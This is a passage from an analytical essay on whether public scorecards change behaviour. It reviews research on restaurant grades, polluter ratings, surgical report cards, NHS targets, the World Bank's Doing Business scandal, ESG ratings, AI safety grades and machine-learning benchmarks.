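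They also found that the model wrongly assumed that admissions for foodborne illness and for other digestive disorders followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. Admissions for foodborne illness were falling there, while those for other digestive disorders were rising. Once they dropped that assumption and compared Los Angeles with its southern neighbours, the estimated effect of mandatory cards was zero.

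Jin and Leslie (2019) published a reply under the same title. They maintained that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California, but accepted that the fall relative to the rest of Southern California was insignificant. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties.

Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, found an immediate effect implausible. Illness had been falling since 1994. Any benefit from the cards should also have appeared in Los Angeles first and spread later, and inspectors there needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants. Instead, the model showed the same fall throughout Southern California in the first quarter of 1998.

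The outbreak explains the figures much better than spillovers do. But the estimate of zero effect has a margin of error of roughly 20% either way, so the cards could have prevented a tenth of these admissions without the study detecting it. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, which still stand. In Los Angeles, what was scored improved and customers took notice, but there is no good evidence that fewer people fell ill.

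Restaurant grading has had problems elsewhere. Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions. According to a case study by the Transparency Policy Project, Ho found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. Owners have less to gain from cleaning if their grade depends heavily on which inspector turns up.

### Ratings of polluters

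The best evidence that a rating can improve an outcome comes from research on pollution. KLD Research & Analytics rated American companies on social and environmental matters, mainly for investors who wanted to avoid irresponsible firms. In 2001 it extended its ratings to all of the 1,000 largest listed companies, and in 2003 to the next 2,000. It chose companies by size, regardless of how much they polluted or whether they wanted to be rated. Researchers could therefore compare newly rated companies with unrated ones without worrying that the most willing companies had volunteered.

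*How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) compared companies' toxic emissions, which those in polluting industries must report to the US Environmental Protection Agency. Companies that got a poor rating later cut their emissions more than companies with better ratings or none. The difference came mainly from highly regulated industries and from companies with cheap ways to improve.

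Emissions are much closer than ratings to what people care about. KLD used some emissions data, but it also considered recycling, legal trouble and what managers told it, so a company could have tried to improve its rating without polluting less. Companies report their own emissions, so they could lie, although they can be fined for false reports.

Sharkey and Bromley (2015) asked in *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?* whether ratings also affect unrated companies. They followed 252 companies from 2000 to 2004 and calculated the share of each company's competitors that KLD had rated. They identified competitors by how similar the product descriptions in their annual filings were. They compared each company with itself over time, as Sauder and Lancaster did with law schools.

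Rated companies cut emissions more as KLD rated more of their competitors. Unrated companies on average did not, but those in highly regulated industries such as mining, chemicals and utilities did. Companies with poor ratings responded to their competitors' ratings only where regulation was heavy or competition was strong.

An unrated company might respond because it expects to be rated next. Sharkey and Bromley compare this to employers without a union who offer better pay and conditions to keep one out. An unrated company might also copy a competitor with a good rating, or pick up new expectations through an industry association. Unrated companies responded only under heavy regulation, which suggests that ratings work better alongside the law than as a replacement for it. However, Sharkey and Bromley call their evidence on different settings preliminary, because ratings and regulation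 were not assigned at random.

The size of the effect is also hard to believe. Across all the companies, each percentage point increase in the share of competitors that were rated went with about 6.6% lower emissions. An increase of 17.6 points, one standard deviation in the sample, would mean a cut of about 70%. The study measured emissions on a logarithmic scale, where a drop from a few thousand pounds to none counts as an enormous fall. A handful of companies may therefore account for much of the result. KLD also expanded in two big steps. The study adjusts for a steady downward trend and for falling emissions among competitors, but another sudden change in those years could still look like a response to ratings.

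The outcome improved in both pollution studies, but it is less clear whether the ratings did. Among the rated companies in Sharkey and Bromley's sample, the share with a poor rating fell from 29.5% in 2001 to 20.9% in 2004, but the share with a good rating also fell, from 11.5% to 4.7%. Sharkey and Bromley see this as a sign that companies weren't gaming the system, because gaming should have produced better ratings. But KLD added many smaller companies between those years, so the figures partly describe different firms, which weakens this evidence.

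The studies also do not establish who applied the pressure. Chicago Booth Review's *One way to tame polluters* (2015) names investors, consumers and employees as people who pay attention to such ratings, and any of them could have been responsible.

### When ratings seem to work

*Digitizing Disclosure* gives direct evidence that a simple format helps people notice a score. It describes an experiment with San Francisco's hygiene scores on the review website Yelp. Posting the scores reduced people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. Adding an alert to the low scorers' pages reduced those intentions by a further 9%, although the alert used the same threshold as before. Restaurants with an alert were also less likely to get a second one. The Los Angeles cards are weaker evidence on format because they made the results both easy to find and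 easy to read.

The evidence also suggests that a rating needs an audience that can act on it. Los Angeles restaurants gained revenue from an A grade, and poorly rated polluters responded to competitors' ratings only where customers had alternatives or regulators were watching. An audience isn't always enough, though. Ho and colleagues cite a study of nursing homes in which report cards led patients to choose better-rated homes but had a minimal effect.

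The effect of a rating also depends on whether its audience agrees on what it wants. Leslie made this point to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) about health insurers. Some people want the cheapest plan and others want the best care at any price, so a single grade would mean different things to them. Restaurant hygiene grades largely avoid this problem because few diners disagree about cleanliness. This is a good argument, though it is not a research finding.

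Whether a company can improve cheaply also matters, according to Chatterji and Toffel's results. Some reductions require little. In one of Sharkey and Bromley's examples, an electronics company lowered its lead emissions by replacing a solder bath every 24 months instead of every 18. A company that has already made all the cheap changes is just as embarrassed by a poor rating but would have to spend much more to improve, so it may prefer to work on the rating instead of its conduct.

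The remaining condition, that the scored item should be close to the outcome, rests mostly on argument, because none of these studies compared a rating close to its outcome with a more distant one. In Los Angeles, inspectors scored food temperature and clean utensils, which plainly affect whether people get ill, yet higher scores didn't bring a detectable fall in illness. Even ratings that look close to the outcome may therefore not improve it. Leslie expected more trouble where the fit is worse, and warned that insurers might change their behaviour to get the best grade even if the criteria were wrong for them.

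## The view that scores pull effort away from unscored work

A rating can improve results on every item it covers and still do harm if people neglect other work to get those results. When staff spend an afternoon preparing for an inspection, other work goes undone, and a study of inspection results alone will miss it. Economists built the standard model of this problem to explain wages, but it applies to public scores with little change.

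### The multitask argument

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the tests and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. The usual economic models couldn't represent the opponents' worry because the worker in them had only one task, so more pay for it meant more work. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them.

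The argument assumes that most people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and that up to that point they are willing to divide their time as their employer asks. Once one task carries a bonus, an hour on that task earns more than an hour on anything else. If the hours are otherwise interchangeable to the worker, they all go into the measured task. Where some unmeasured work is essential, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus. This can be true even if the employer can measure the measured task perfectly.

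Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common. A builder hurrying to earn the bonus would take less care over things the homeowner can't easily measure. Commercial buyers do offer such bonuses, perhaps because commercial building is more standardised and they can check its quality. The pattern fits the model but has other possible explanations. Holmstrom and Milgrom themselves point out that homeowners often change the design partway through, which would make a deadline hard to enforce.

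### A worked example

The same reasoning applies to an organisation that faces a scorecard. Suppose it chooses an amount *a* of scored effort and an amount *b* of unscored effort. It gains *m*(*a* + *b*) from the work itself, whatever its grade. The scorecard adds *wa*, where *w* is the benefit that each unit of scored effort brings through a better grade. The effort reduces the organisation's payoff by (*a*² + *b*²)/2 + *kab*. The squared terms make each kind of work harder to expand as the organisation does more of it, and *k* measures how much doing one kind makes the other harder.

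The organisation expands each kind of work until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. For scored work this happens when a + kb = m + w, and for unscored work when b + ka = m. With m = 1, the solutions are:

| Overlap (k) | Weight of the scorecard (w) | Scored effort (a) | Unscored effort (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
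| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

When k = 0.5, a scorecard with a weight of 0.5 doubles scored effort, halves unscored effort and raises total effort from 1.33 to 1.67. It adds 0.67 units of scored work and removes 0.33 units of unscored work, so it does good only if a unit of unscored work is worth less than twice a unit of scored work. Including the burden of the extra effort on the organisation would make this test stricter. At a weight of 1, unscored work stops.

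The scorecard displaces no unscored work when k = 0. When k is negative, the two kinds of work help each other, and the scorecard increases both. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for this. If teaching basic skills made it easier to teach higher-order thinking, the case for rewarding test scores would be stronger.

Displacement therefore depends on whether scored and unscored work compete for the same people, time and money. A hospital that meets a target by hiring nurses with new money may do so without harming other care, while one that moves nurses from another ward will probably make care there worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend splitting jobs so that one worker does the easily measured tasks and another does the rest. In an organisation that is being scored, this would protect the unscored work only while that work kept its own budget.

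An employer who notices that a bonus is pulling effort away from other work can reduce the bonus. Raters have less control over the rewards for a good score, because those depend mostly on how applicants, customers or investors use it.

### Displacement and gaming

Displacing effort differs from gaming, though a rising score can mislead people in both cases. Teachers who drop essay writing to drill arithmetic displace effort, and their pupils do get better at arithmetic. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her geography pupils answers to questions on a statewide test in 1989. She was gaming the test, and law schools gamed their ranking when they steered low-scoring applicants into part-time programmes that it didn't count. A report on English hospitals by the health data company Dr Foster, covered by National Health Executive, calls an excessive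 focus on what managers measure "tunnel vision" and keeps "gaming" for manipulating the data.

Gaming and displacement need different remedies. An auditor who checks the figures may catch gaming, but will find nothing wrong if effort has only been displaced, because the figures are accurate.

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) examines when a scoring rule can get people to make real improvements instead of gaming it. Suppose a teacher marks pupils on homework and an exam. An hour of study adds two points to each mark. An hour of copying adds three points to the homework mark, and an hour of preparing crib notes adds three to the exam mark. If the teacher gives the two marks equal weight, study earns four points an hour and cheating earns three, so pupils study. If homework counts for nearly everything, copying earns more than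 study, so they copy.

If cheating gets easier and adds five points an hour, a pupil who spends half an hour on each kind of cheating gains 2.5 points on both marks. That is more than an hour of study would add to either, so no choice of weights can make study the better option. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, in general, no scoring rule will get the effort an evaluator wants if people can improve their measured results by switching that effort to other actions. If they can't, a simple weighted sum of the scores is enough. So a rater who discovers gaming can sometimes fix it by changing the weights, but in other cases has to make the gaming harder or measure something else.

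Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that people know the rule and how their actions affect the score. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to people who only partly know these things, as is more common when a panel of reviewers assigns the grades.

### Report cards for heart surgery

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on patients' deaths after coronary bypass surgery. Supporters thought they would help patients find the best surgeons and give surgeons a reason to improve, according to NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*. Sceptics thought surgeons would turn away the sickest patients.

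Turning away a few very sick patients can greatly improve a surgeon's score. Suppose a surgeon operates on 200 people a year and four die, a rate of 2%. If two of those deaths come from a group of ten very sick patients, refusing all ten lowers the rate to about 1% without any improvement in the surgery. Raters can adjust for how ill patients are, but a surgeon often knows things about a patient that the adjustment leaves out.

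For the same reason, death rates among surgery patients can't show whether report cards work. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) avoided this problem by using national data from Medicare, the public insurance programme that covers older Americans, to follow patients at risk of heart surgery, whether or not they had an operation. Doctors can't choose who has a heart attack, so their decisions about whom to operate on didn't change which patients were studied. The study compared patients in New York and Pennsylvania, which had report cards, with patients in states without them.

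Supporters were right that patients would end up at hospitals that suited them better. But hospitals also chose their patients. According to a summary by the University of Bristol, they offered fewer bypass operations to severely ill people and used less effective treatments that the report cards didn't cover. Overall, care used more resources and health got worse, especially among sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had done harm, at least in the short run. The time frame matters because surgeons can start refusing patients immediately, while retraining a surgical team takes much longer.

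Others read the evidence more favourably. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) cites Dranove and colleagues and a 2012 study by Chen and Meinecke for the view that public report cards lead to better care as well as patient selection. The post concludes that report cards have neither effect unless the public can see them. If this is right, the same pressure makes surgeons improve and avoid risky patients, so a rater can't easily get the improvement without the avoidance.

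### Targets in English hospitals

In the 2000s the British government set targets for the National Health Service in England and rated each NHS trust, a local body that runs hospitals or other services, from zero to three stars. Chief executives of trusts with no stars risked losing their jobs, while trusts with three stars gained more independence.

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes a system of health care targets combined with "an element of terror" and compares it to Soviet planning. Bevan and Hood argue that the system assumed that the measured part of health care can stand for the whole and that gaming doesn't matter. The first assumption failed at Bristol Eye Hospital, which met its target for new patients' appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost vision as a result. This was displacement,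 because the hospital really did see new patients sooner. Some emergency departments, by contrast, gamed a target to treat patients within four hours of arrival by leaving them in ambulances outside until staff were ready.

*Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a shorter article for doctors, points out that people outside a hospital can learn little from a target reported as met. The hospital may have done well overall, or it may have done well on what the government measured and badly on everything else. It may also have hit the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or missed it and hidden the fact. Waiting times are among the few things a government can measure well. Death rates are a poorer guide and can raise false alarms, and there were no usable data for most of the clinical quality of care.

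But the targets did achieve what the government most wanted. The writer Nicholas Timmins, quoted by LSE, had "no doubt" that they worked, because waiting times in England fell "sharply and steadily". Patients care about waiting for its own sake, so this was a real benefit, unlike a law school's higher median test score. Timmins attributes the success to targets focusing managers' effort on waiting times. That explanation is consistent with the multitask model, but it doesn't show what managers gave less attention to. Weighing the gains against the losses would require data on the unmeasured care.

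### Countries that reformed for a rank

The World Bank's Doing Business report shows the same problem among countries. From 2003, the Bank measured how much time and money firms spent on tasks such as registering, getting a building permit or paying taxes. A 2005 staff report observed that "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win". The Bank published its first full ranking of countries in 2006 to create competition.

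Governments took the ranking seriously. In *The Power of Ranking*, Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) collected 51 news stories from 2016 that cited senior officials about the ranking. In half of the 26 countries involved, officials had publicly committed to a target rank. Indonesia's president wanted his country to rise from 109th to 40th, and Russia's wanted his to reach 20th by 2018.

More than 50 countries also had committees that used the Doing Business indicators to plan reforms. From 2007 to 2014, these countries made an average of 2.7 scored reforms a year, compared with 1.2 elsewhere. They rose 11 places on average, while the rest fell 13. Governments that set up a committee were probably already keener on reform, so this gap overstates what committees achieved. The gain per reform is more telling. Each reform raised a country with a committee by about 1.03 places, compared with 0.55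 for one without. Doshi and colleagues take this as a sign that countries with committees were picking reforms for their effect on the rank, although these countries might also have gained more per reform because their reforms were better.

The evidence that publishing ranks sped up reform is weaker. Doshi and colleagues looked for a break in 2006 in four measures of how hard it is to start a business. After allowing for the existing trend, they found that the number of procedures was about 2% lower and the cost about 5% lower, but both results fall just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. They found no clear break in the days required or the minimum capital. The Bank had been publishing the underlying data for several years by then, which would blur any sudden change.

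Governments often said they wanted a better rank to attract investors, and Doshi and colleagues tested whether investors care. They gave 150 American investment professionals the same four economic facts about an unnamed country. One group also learned that the country ranked 30th, another that it ranked 130th, and a third learned no rank. On a seven-point scale, the group told 130th was about a point less willing to recommend investing than either of the others. A rank of 30th made no significant difference compared with no rank. If investors with much more information react the same way, politicians had some reason to fear a bad rank.

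A country usually rose in the rankings by making its rules cheaper or quicker to comply with. The Bank gave little or no credit for protecting workers or the environment, and looked mainly at rules on paper. In a 2011 study that Doshi and colleagues discuss, Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett compared the rankings with surveys of firms and found them largely unrelated to what firms experienced. Firms in some countries that ranked low on building permits got them faster than firms in higher-ranked countries.

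*The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, by the Bank's own Independent Evaluation Group, agrees that the ranking motivated reform. But the evaluators had difficulty finding any systematic link between a country's progress on the indicators and its growth, employment, trade or foreign investment. They warned that governments have limited capacity for reform and should use it to fix whatever is holding firms back, which the ranking might not cover.

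Nobody counted the reforms that governments put off, so this argument about displacement doesn't measure how much occurred. The evaluators also found the opposite effect in several countries, where agencies that governments had created to climb the ranking later took on broader reforms that it didn't score. This would be a negative k in the worked example.

### When the pressure reaches the rater

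A government that wants a better rank can change its laws or pressure the people who compute the ranking. In June 2020, World Bank staff reported irregularities in the data for two editions of Doing Business. The World Bank (2020) published corrections for four countries that December, and in January 2021 it hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. For *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees.

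China had ranked 78th in the 2017 edition, and its officials complained repeatedly that this did not reflect their reforms. At the time, the Bank was asking its member governments, including China, for more capital. In October 2017 staff finished a new edition that put China 85th. China's score had gone up, but countries near it had improved more. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked staff to test the effect of counting Hong Kong as part of China, which would have raised China to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons and, according to the investigators, pressed for another solution.

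A few managers then searched for data points they could defend changing. They altered three, which raised China's score by nearly a point and put it back at 78th. One change gave China more credit for a law on secured loans. This suited them because experts disagreed about what the law did and the change would not affect any other country's data.

AP's *Inquiry puts ex-World Bank officials under scrutiny on China* (2021) reports that Georgieva disagreed with the findings. The investigators found no proof that Kim had directly ordered illegitimate changes and did not accuse Chinese officials of acting improperly.

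Two years later, staff raised Saudi Arabia's score so it would overtake Jordan at the top of a list of the most improved countries. They also withheld credit for three reforms in Azerbaijan, which dropped the country from the list. Machen and colleagues attribute both changes to instructions from Simeon Djankov, a senior Bank official and one of the report's founders. Most of the Doing Business staff they interviewed said they feared retaliation from him.

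The Bank also had a commercial interest in the results. It sold advice to governments, including on matters that Doing Business scored, and Saudi Arabia was a major customer. A higher Saudi rank would make the advice look effective. The investigators warned that selling advice to countries it ranked could make it look as if they were paying for their ranks.

The World Bank (2021) ended its Doing Business report on 16 September 2021. Paul Romer, the economist who had been responsible for the 2017 edition, wrote in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that events had confirmed his concern about how easily people could manipulate the rankings.

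The World Bank launched Business Ready, the successor to Doing Business, in 2024. Lawder's *World Bank launches new business climate survey*, published by Reuters, reports that it began with 50 economies and scored them in three categories designed to avoid the old problems. The Bank's *General Methodology* says the data come from expert questionnaires about rules and public services and from surveys of firms about how things work in practice. This answers the complaint that Doing Business looked mostly at rules on paper. *Business Ready 2025* covers 101 economies and considers the interests of workers, consumers and the environment as well as those of firms, so it scores some work that used to go unscored.

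Officials still look for a single rank. In January 2026 the head of the Philippines' anti-red-tape agency welcomed his country's result as 53rd out of 101, according to The Manila Times' *Philippines ranks 53rd in World Bank's 2025 business readiness report* (2026).

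## The view that scorecards change little

Many governments changed their laws to climb the Doing Business ranking, yet a country's rank had little to do with how quickly its firms actually got a permit. Sceptics expect the same of most scorecards. They think an organisation responds to an outside evaluation with policies, reports and committees, while its staff keep working much as before. If they are right, scorecards do little good, but they also take little time away from other work, apart from the hours spent on the documents.

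### Policies on paper

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, gave sociologists their standard account of decoupling. They distinguished an organisation's formal structure, meaning its departments, job titles and written policies, from the work people actually do. They thought organisations often build formal structure to look legitimate, whereas earlier theories held that they build it to coordinate complicated work. Once the law and public opinion expect a large company to have a safety department, a company without one looks negligent, whatever its accident record.

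General rules often fit particular work badly. For example, a government may require a curriculum that doesn't suit a school's pupils. Enforcing it would make the teaching worse, but the school would lose support if it openly rejected it. So the school officially keeps the curriculum, lets teachers use their judgement and avoids looking too closely at what happens in class. Nobody has to be cynical for this to work, because staff and outsiders assume that everyone is acting in good faith, and the work often gets done reasonably well.

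Meyer and Rowan expected organisations in the same industry to have similar policies but quite different practices. If they were right, a scorecard that gives points for having a policy could show a whole industry improving when only its written policies have changed.

They also thought decoupling was harder where outsiders can judge the product. A customer or a government inspector can examine a car, but it is much harder to tell whether a school has taught its pupils well. They observed that schools and hospitals tended to play down data on achievement and cure rates. Since they wrote in 1977, governments have published a lot of such data, including death rates for heart surgeons' patients in New York. The sceptical case is therefore weaker for scorecards that measure results than for those that mostly collect paperwork.

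The accounting scholar Michael Power argued that even a formal inspection may check only paperwork. From the early 1980s, Britain and North America added medical, environmental, teaching and many other audits to financial ones. Power called these audits "rituals of verification" in *The Audit Society*. Auditors can't watch every lesson or operation, so they check whether the organisation has a system for controlling quality and whether it kept records. A university can pass a teaching audit because it has the right forms and committee minutes, without any auditor finding out whether its students learned anything. This gives the university a reason to put more effort into forms and minutes.

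*Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) sets out a model of how audits keep spreading, and concludes that they can also add value. But Power's original worry that audits can be empty applies to any rater that depends on documents, including the Future of Life Institute.

### Scores that rise within a month

Environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings of companies offer a way to test for decoupling. *ESG Ratings Management* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2024) uses monthly data from 2009 to 2019 from Sustainalytics, a large ESG rater. Each Sustainalytics rating was a weighted sum of scores on dozens of criteria, and the rater sometimes changed the weights. When it raised a criterion's weight by one percentage point, companies' scores on that criterion rose in the same month by about 14% of a typical change.

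A company can't usually reform itself in a month. But if the improvements were real, they should have led to fewer scandals or less pollution. Cornaggia and Cornaggia isolated the part of each score that moved with the weights and found that it didn't predict fewer news reports of harmful incidents over the following year. It also barely predicted how companies handled toxic chemicals over the following two years.

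The effect was largest for criteria meant to measure how prepared a company was. Companies could meet many of these by drafting a policy, for instance on money laundering or data privacy. They could submit the policy when Sustainalytics sent them a draft of their assessment for comment.

Sustainalytics might instead have changed how it scored a criterion when it changed the criterion's weight. Scores did become more volatile in those months, which fits this explanation. But a change in scoring should raise some scores and lower others, and Cornaggia and Cornaggia found that higher weights went with higher scores on average. This makes the explanation less likely, though Sustainalytics could also have started scoring more generously.

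These results seem to conflict with Chatterji and Toffel's finding that companies cut toxic emissions after a poor rating. But companies may respond differently to a poor overall rating, which can embarrass them for years, than to a small change in a formula, which they can address by submitting a document.

Decoupling can occur even when investors and customers care about ESG issues. Scores responded more strongly to the weights at companies with more ESG-focused investors, and at those that earned more of their revenue in Europe, where customers and investors care more about these issues. According to *Tilting the Wrong Firms* (Bams and van der Kroft, 2022), investors might make the problem worse because they find it hard to judge a company's actual conduct, so they put money into companies with high ratings. This makes capital cheaper for a company that improves its rating without improving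 anything else. In a later version of the paper, Bams and van der Kroft (2023) observe that promising improvement is easy because it mostly means writing an ambitious report.

### When raters disagree

Raters that contradict each other also put less pressure on companies. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ESG ratings that six raters gave the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For credit ratings, the correlation is about 0.99. The ESG raters agreed least about governance, with an average correlation of 0.30.

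To find out why, Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water and labour practices. All six raters covered only ten of these. For each pair of raters, they then split the disagreement into three parts:

| Source of disagreement | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: raters cover different things | Only one rater considers lobbying | 38% |
| Measurement: raters assess the same thing differently | One judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | 56% |
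| Weights: raters give the same things different importance | One counts labour practices for more than another does | 6% |

The researchers attributed a gap between two raters to scope when it came from categories that only one of them covered. For shared categories, they gave both raters the same weights, so any gap that remained came from measurement. Weights accounted for whatever scope and measurement did not explain. With another statistical method, scope mattered as much as measurement, but weights still mattered little.

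Raters could therefore agree on weights and still disagree about most companies. Berg and colleagues consider differences in scope and weights legitimate, because investors care about different things. They worry more about differences in measurement, because raters then reach different conclusions about the same aspect of the same company.

Part of the disagreement came from a halo effect. A company that scored well with a rater in one category tended to score well with that rater in others. This effect explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. One possible reason is that an analyst who assesses a whole company forms a general impression of it. Another is that some raters won't give a good score on an indicator if the company left the matching question blank, however well it performs.

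Berg and colleagues expect disagreement among raters to weaken companies' incentives to improve. A company can't tell which changes investors will reward, and an expensive reform may raise its score with one rater but not with the other five.

Disagreement among raters also lets a company choose which rating to advertise. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of the six raters has the average correlation of 0.54, a company that one rater puts above average has about a one in three chance of being below average with another. Under the same assumptions, a company's best rating of the six will on average be 0.86 standard deviations above the mean, so a typical company could truthfully advertise a rating in about the top fifth of a rater's scores.

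Business schools are selective about the rankings they display. *Strategic Disclosure* (Luca and Smith, 2014) examined which rankings 240 American business schools displayed on their websites. The top tens of five publications together included 15 different schools, so schools had plenty of choice. The Princeton Review, an education company, also published an unordered list of good schools. None of the top 50 in U.S. News mentioned being on this list, but 30% of the schools that U.S. News left unranked did. Among schools that cited a ranking, 72% left out or blurred some detail, for example by writing "top 20" when they were exactly 20th.

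Applicants don't seem to punish business schools for being absent from some rankings. The Oxford researcher Chris Moos studied this using data on where applicants sent their scores on the GMAT, a business school admission test (*3 things your school should do to perform best across rankings*, Moos, 2026). According to Poets&Quants' *Maximizing Ranking Performance May Be a Losing Strategy for Business Schools* (2026), schools missing from as many as three major rankings still attracted strong interest if they did well in others. Law schools didn't have this freedom because they had one dominant ranking.

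However, disagreement among raters isn't always a fault. *The Market for ESG Ratings*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argues that why raters disagree matters more than whether they do. Disagreement also doesn't remove all pressure on companies, since those in Cornaggia and Cornaggia's study responded to Sustainalytics even though it was only one of many raters.

### Who acts on an AI safety grade?

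Law schools had to respond to the U.S. News rankings because applicants did. Sauder and Lancaster found that small differences in rank mattered most to applicants with high test scores, the ones schools most wanted. Similarly, in a survey by the consultancy ERM, described in *Demand for ESG ratings remains strong but companies seek more alignment*, companies named investor demand as their most important reason for dealing with ESG raters.

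There seems to be no comparable evidence about AI safety grades. No study appears to have measured whether a better grade brings a developer more business customers, cheaper capital or more job applicants. No documented case has come to light in which an insurer set a premium, a procurement office chose a supplier or a legislature wrote a rule because of a grade.

Some companies and job candidates may still use the grades. Companies rarely explain publicly why they chose a supplier, and job candidates have no reason to explain publicly why they chose an employer. Any effect would also be hard to detect. Sauder and Lancaster had eight years of published admissions figures for more than 170 schools, whereas the July 2026 AI Safety Index covered nine companies. Those companies' sales probably depend far more on their latest models than on their grades.

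Still, scorecards may get limited use. A business customer mostly needs to know whether a particular model will leak its data or make costly mistakes, which a grade for the whole company doesn't show. A customer who insists on a supplier with good marks can't find one, because no company got more than a C+. Job candidates seem more likely to use the grades, since researchers who worry about AI risk have a reason to compare employers, but this is a guess.

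Journalists have reported the grades, and Meta has started answering the index's questionnaire, so at least some people are paying attention. A company might also respond to an audience it expects but doesn't yet have, as unrated polluters in highly regulated industries may have done when KLD rated their competitors.

### Can a policy adopted for show become real?

Critics of the sceptical view point out that organisations can't improve their score on every measure just by writing a policy. The U.S. News formula, for example, used test scores and graduates' employment, which a law school couldn't improve that way. Similarly, an AI developer can't raise its model's benchmark score by publishing a document, although it may be able to game the benchmark in other ways.

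Another reply is that a policy adopted for show can become binding later. An employee can quote it to a manager, a journalist can compare it with what the company did, and a court or regulator can hold the company to it. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, has brought cases against companies that broke their own privacy policies. Meyer and Rowan themselves made a similar point, that people who publicly commit to an organisation's official picture of itself also commit to making things work behind the scenes.

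The evidence is mixed. Some government agencies created to improve a Doing Business ranking moved on to broader reforms, which suggests that something created for a score can acquire a purpose of its own. But Cornaggia and Cornaggia found almost no sign within two years that companies' conduct had improved, as it eventually should have if they had come to follow the policies they wrote for Sustainalytics. Two years may be too short for a lawsuit or an internal dispute to test a policy, and an average across many companies could hide a few that did come to follow theirs.

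A voluntary policy may not bind a company for long, because the company can often rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient, as several AI developers did with their pledges to pause development.

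## Does competing on benchmarks produce real progress in machine learning?

A developer can't raise a benchmark score just by writing a policy, so competition on benchmarks should produce real improvement more often than competition on grades, unless developers find ways to pass the test without getting better at anything else. Machine learning is a good place to check this because the field has organised itself around benchmark scores for almost forty years, and researchers can rerun old models on new tests.

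### How one score came to organise the field

Early AI researchers had no agreed way to judge each other's work. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) use 45 interviews, archives and 90,000 papers to trace how that changed. From the 1960s, the American defence research agency DARPA gave a few elite university groups two to three million dollars a year with few conditions. In the 1980s, its managers often lacked the expertise to assess the work they funded, and some judged projects by how confident or nervous the speaker seemed. Rival schools of thought demonstrated programs that solved small puzzles but rarely worked on larger problems. Commercial AI products also disappointed, and by the late 1980s much of the funding had disappeared.

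In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a competition. Each team would run its system on recordings it had not seen. The system that transcribed the most words correctly would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. The first contest, in 1987, matched a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University against a statistical one from BBN Technologies. Linguists had dismissed the statistical approach as "dumb engineering". It won narrowly that year and clearly the next, when five more teams took part.

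Counting correct words is a crude measure because it gives trivial and crucial words equal weight. But it settled a dispute that years of argument had not, and other areas of AI soon copied the format.

Defenders say benchmarks make research faster and more open. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021), an otherwise critical study, lists several advantages. A rich institution can pay to collect and label the data, and then anyone can compete. Researchers can also agree quickly on which method is better, without waiting for peer review or a theory that explains the result.

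Benchmarks also let unfashionable ideas win. By the early 2000s most researchers had lost interest in neural networks, which were slow and awkward to train. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet entered the annual contest on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and beat its nearest rival by about ten percentage points. Its design closely resembled a network from 1989. The main difference was that AlexNet had 60 million adjustable parameters instead of about 10,000. Graphics chips had made it practical to train a network that large. A committee of experts might well have turned the project down, but its score in the contest was hard to dispute.

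It is harder to say how much of the later progress is due to benchmarks. Faster chips, larger datasets and enormous corporate budgets arrived in the same years, and no comparable field had all of these without benchmarks.

### State-of-the-art chasing

As benchmarks spread, a record score went from one way to impress reviewers to almost a requirement for publication. According to Koch and Peterson, the safest career choice is then to modify the current record-holding method slightly, since an original method will probably score worse at first even if it has more potential.

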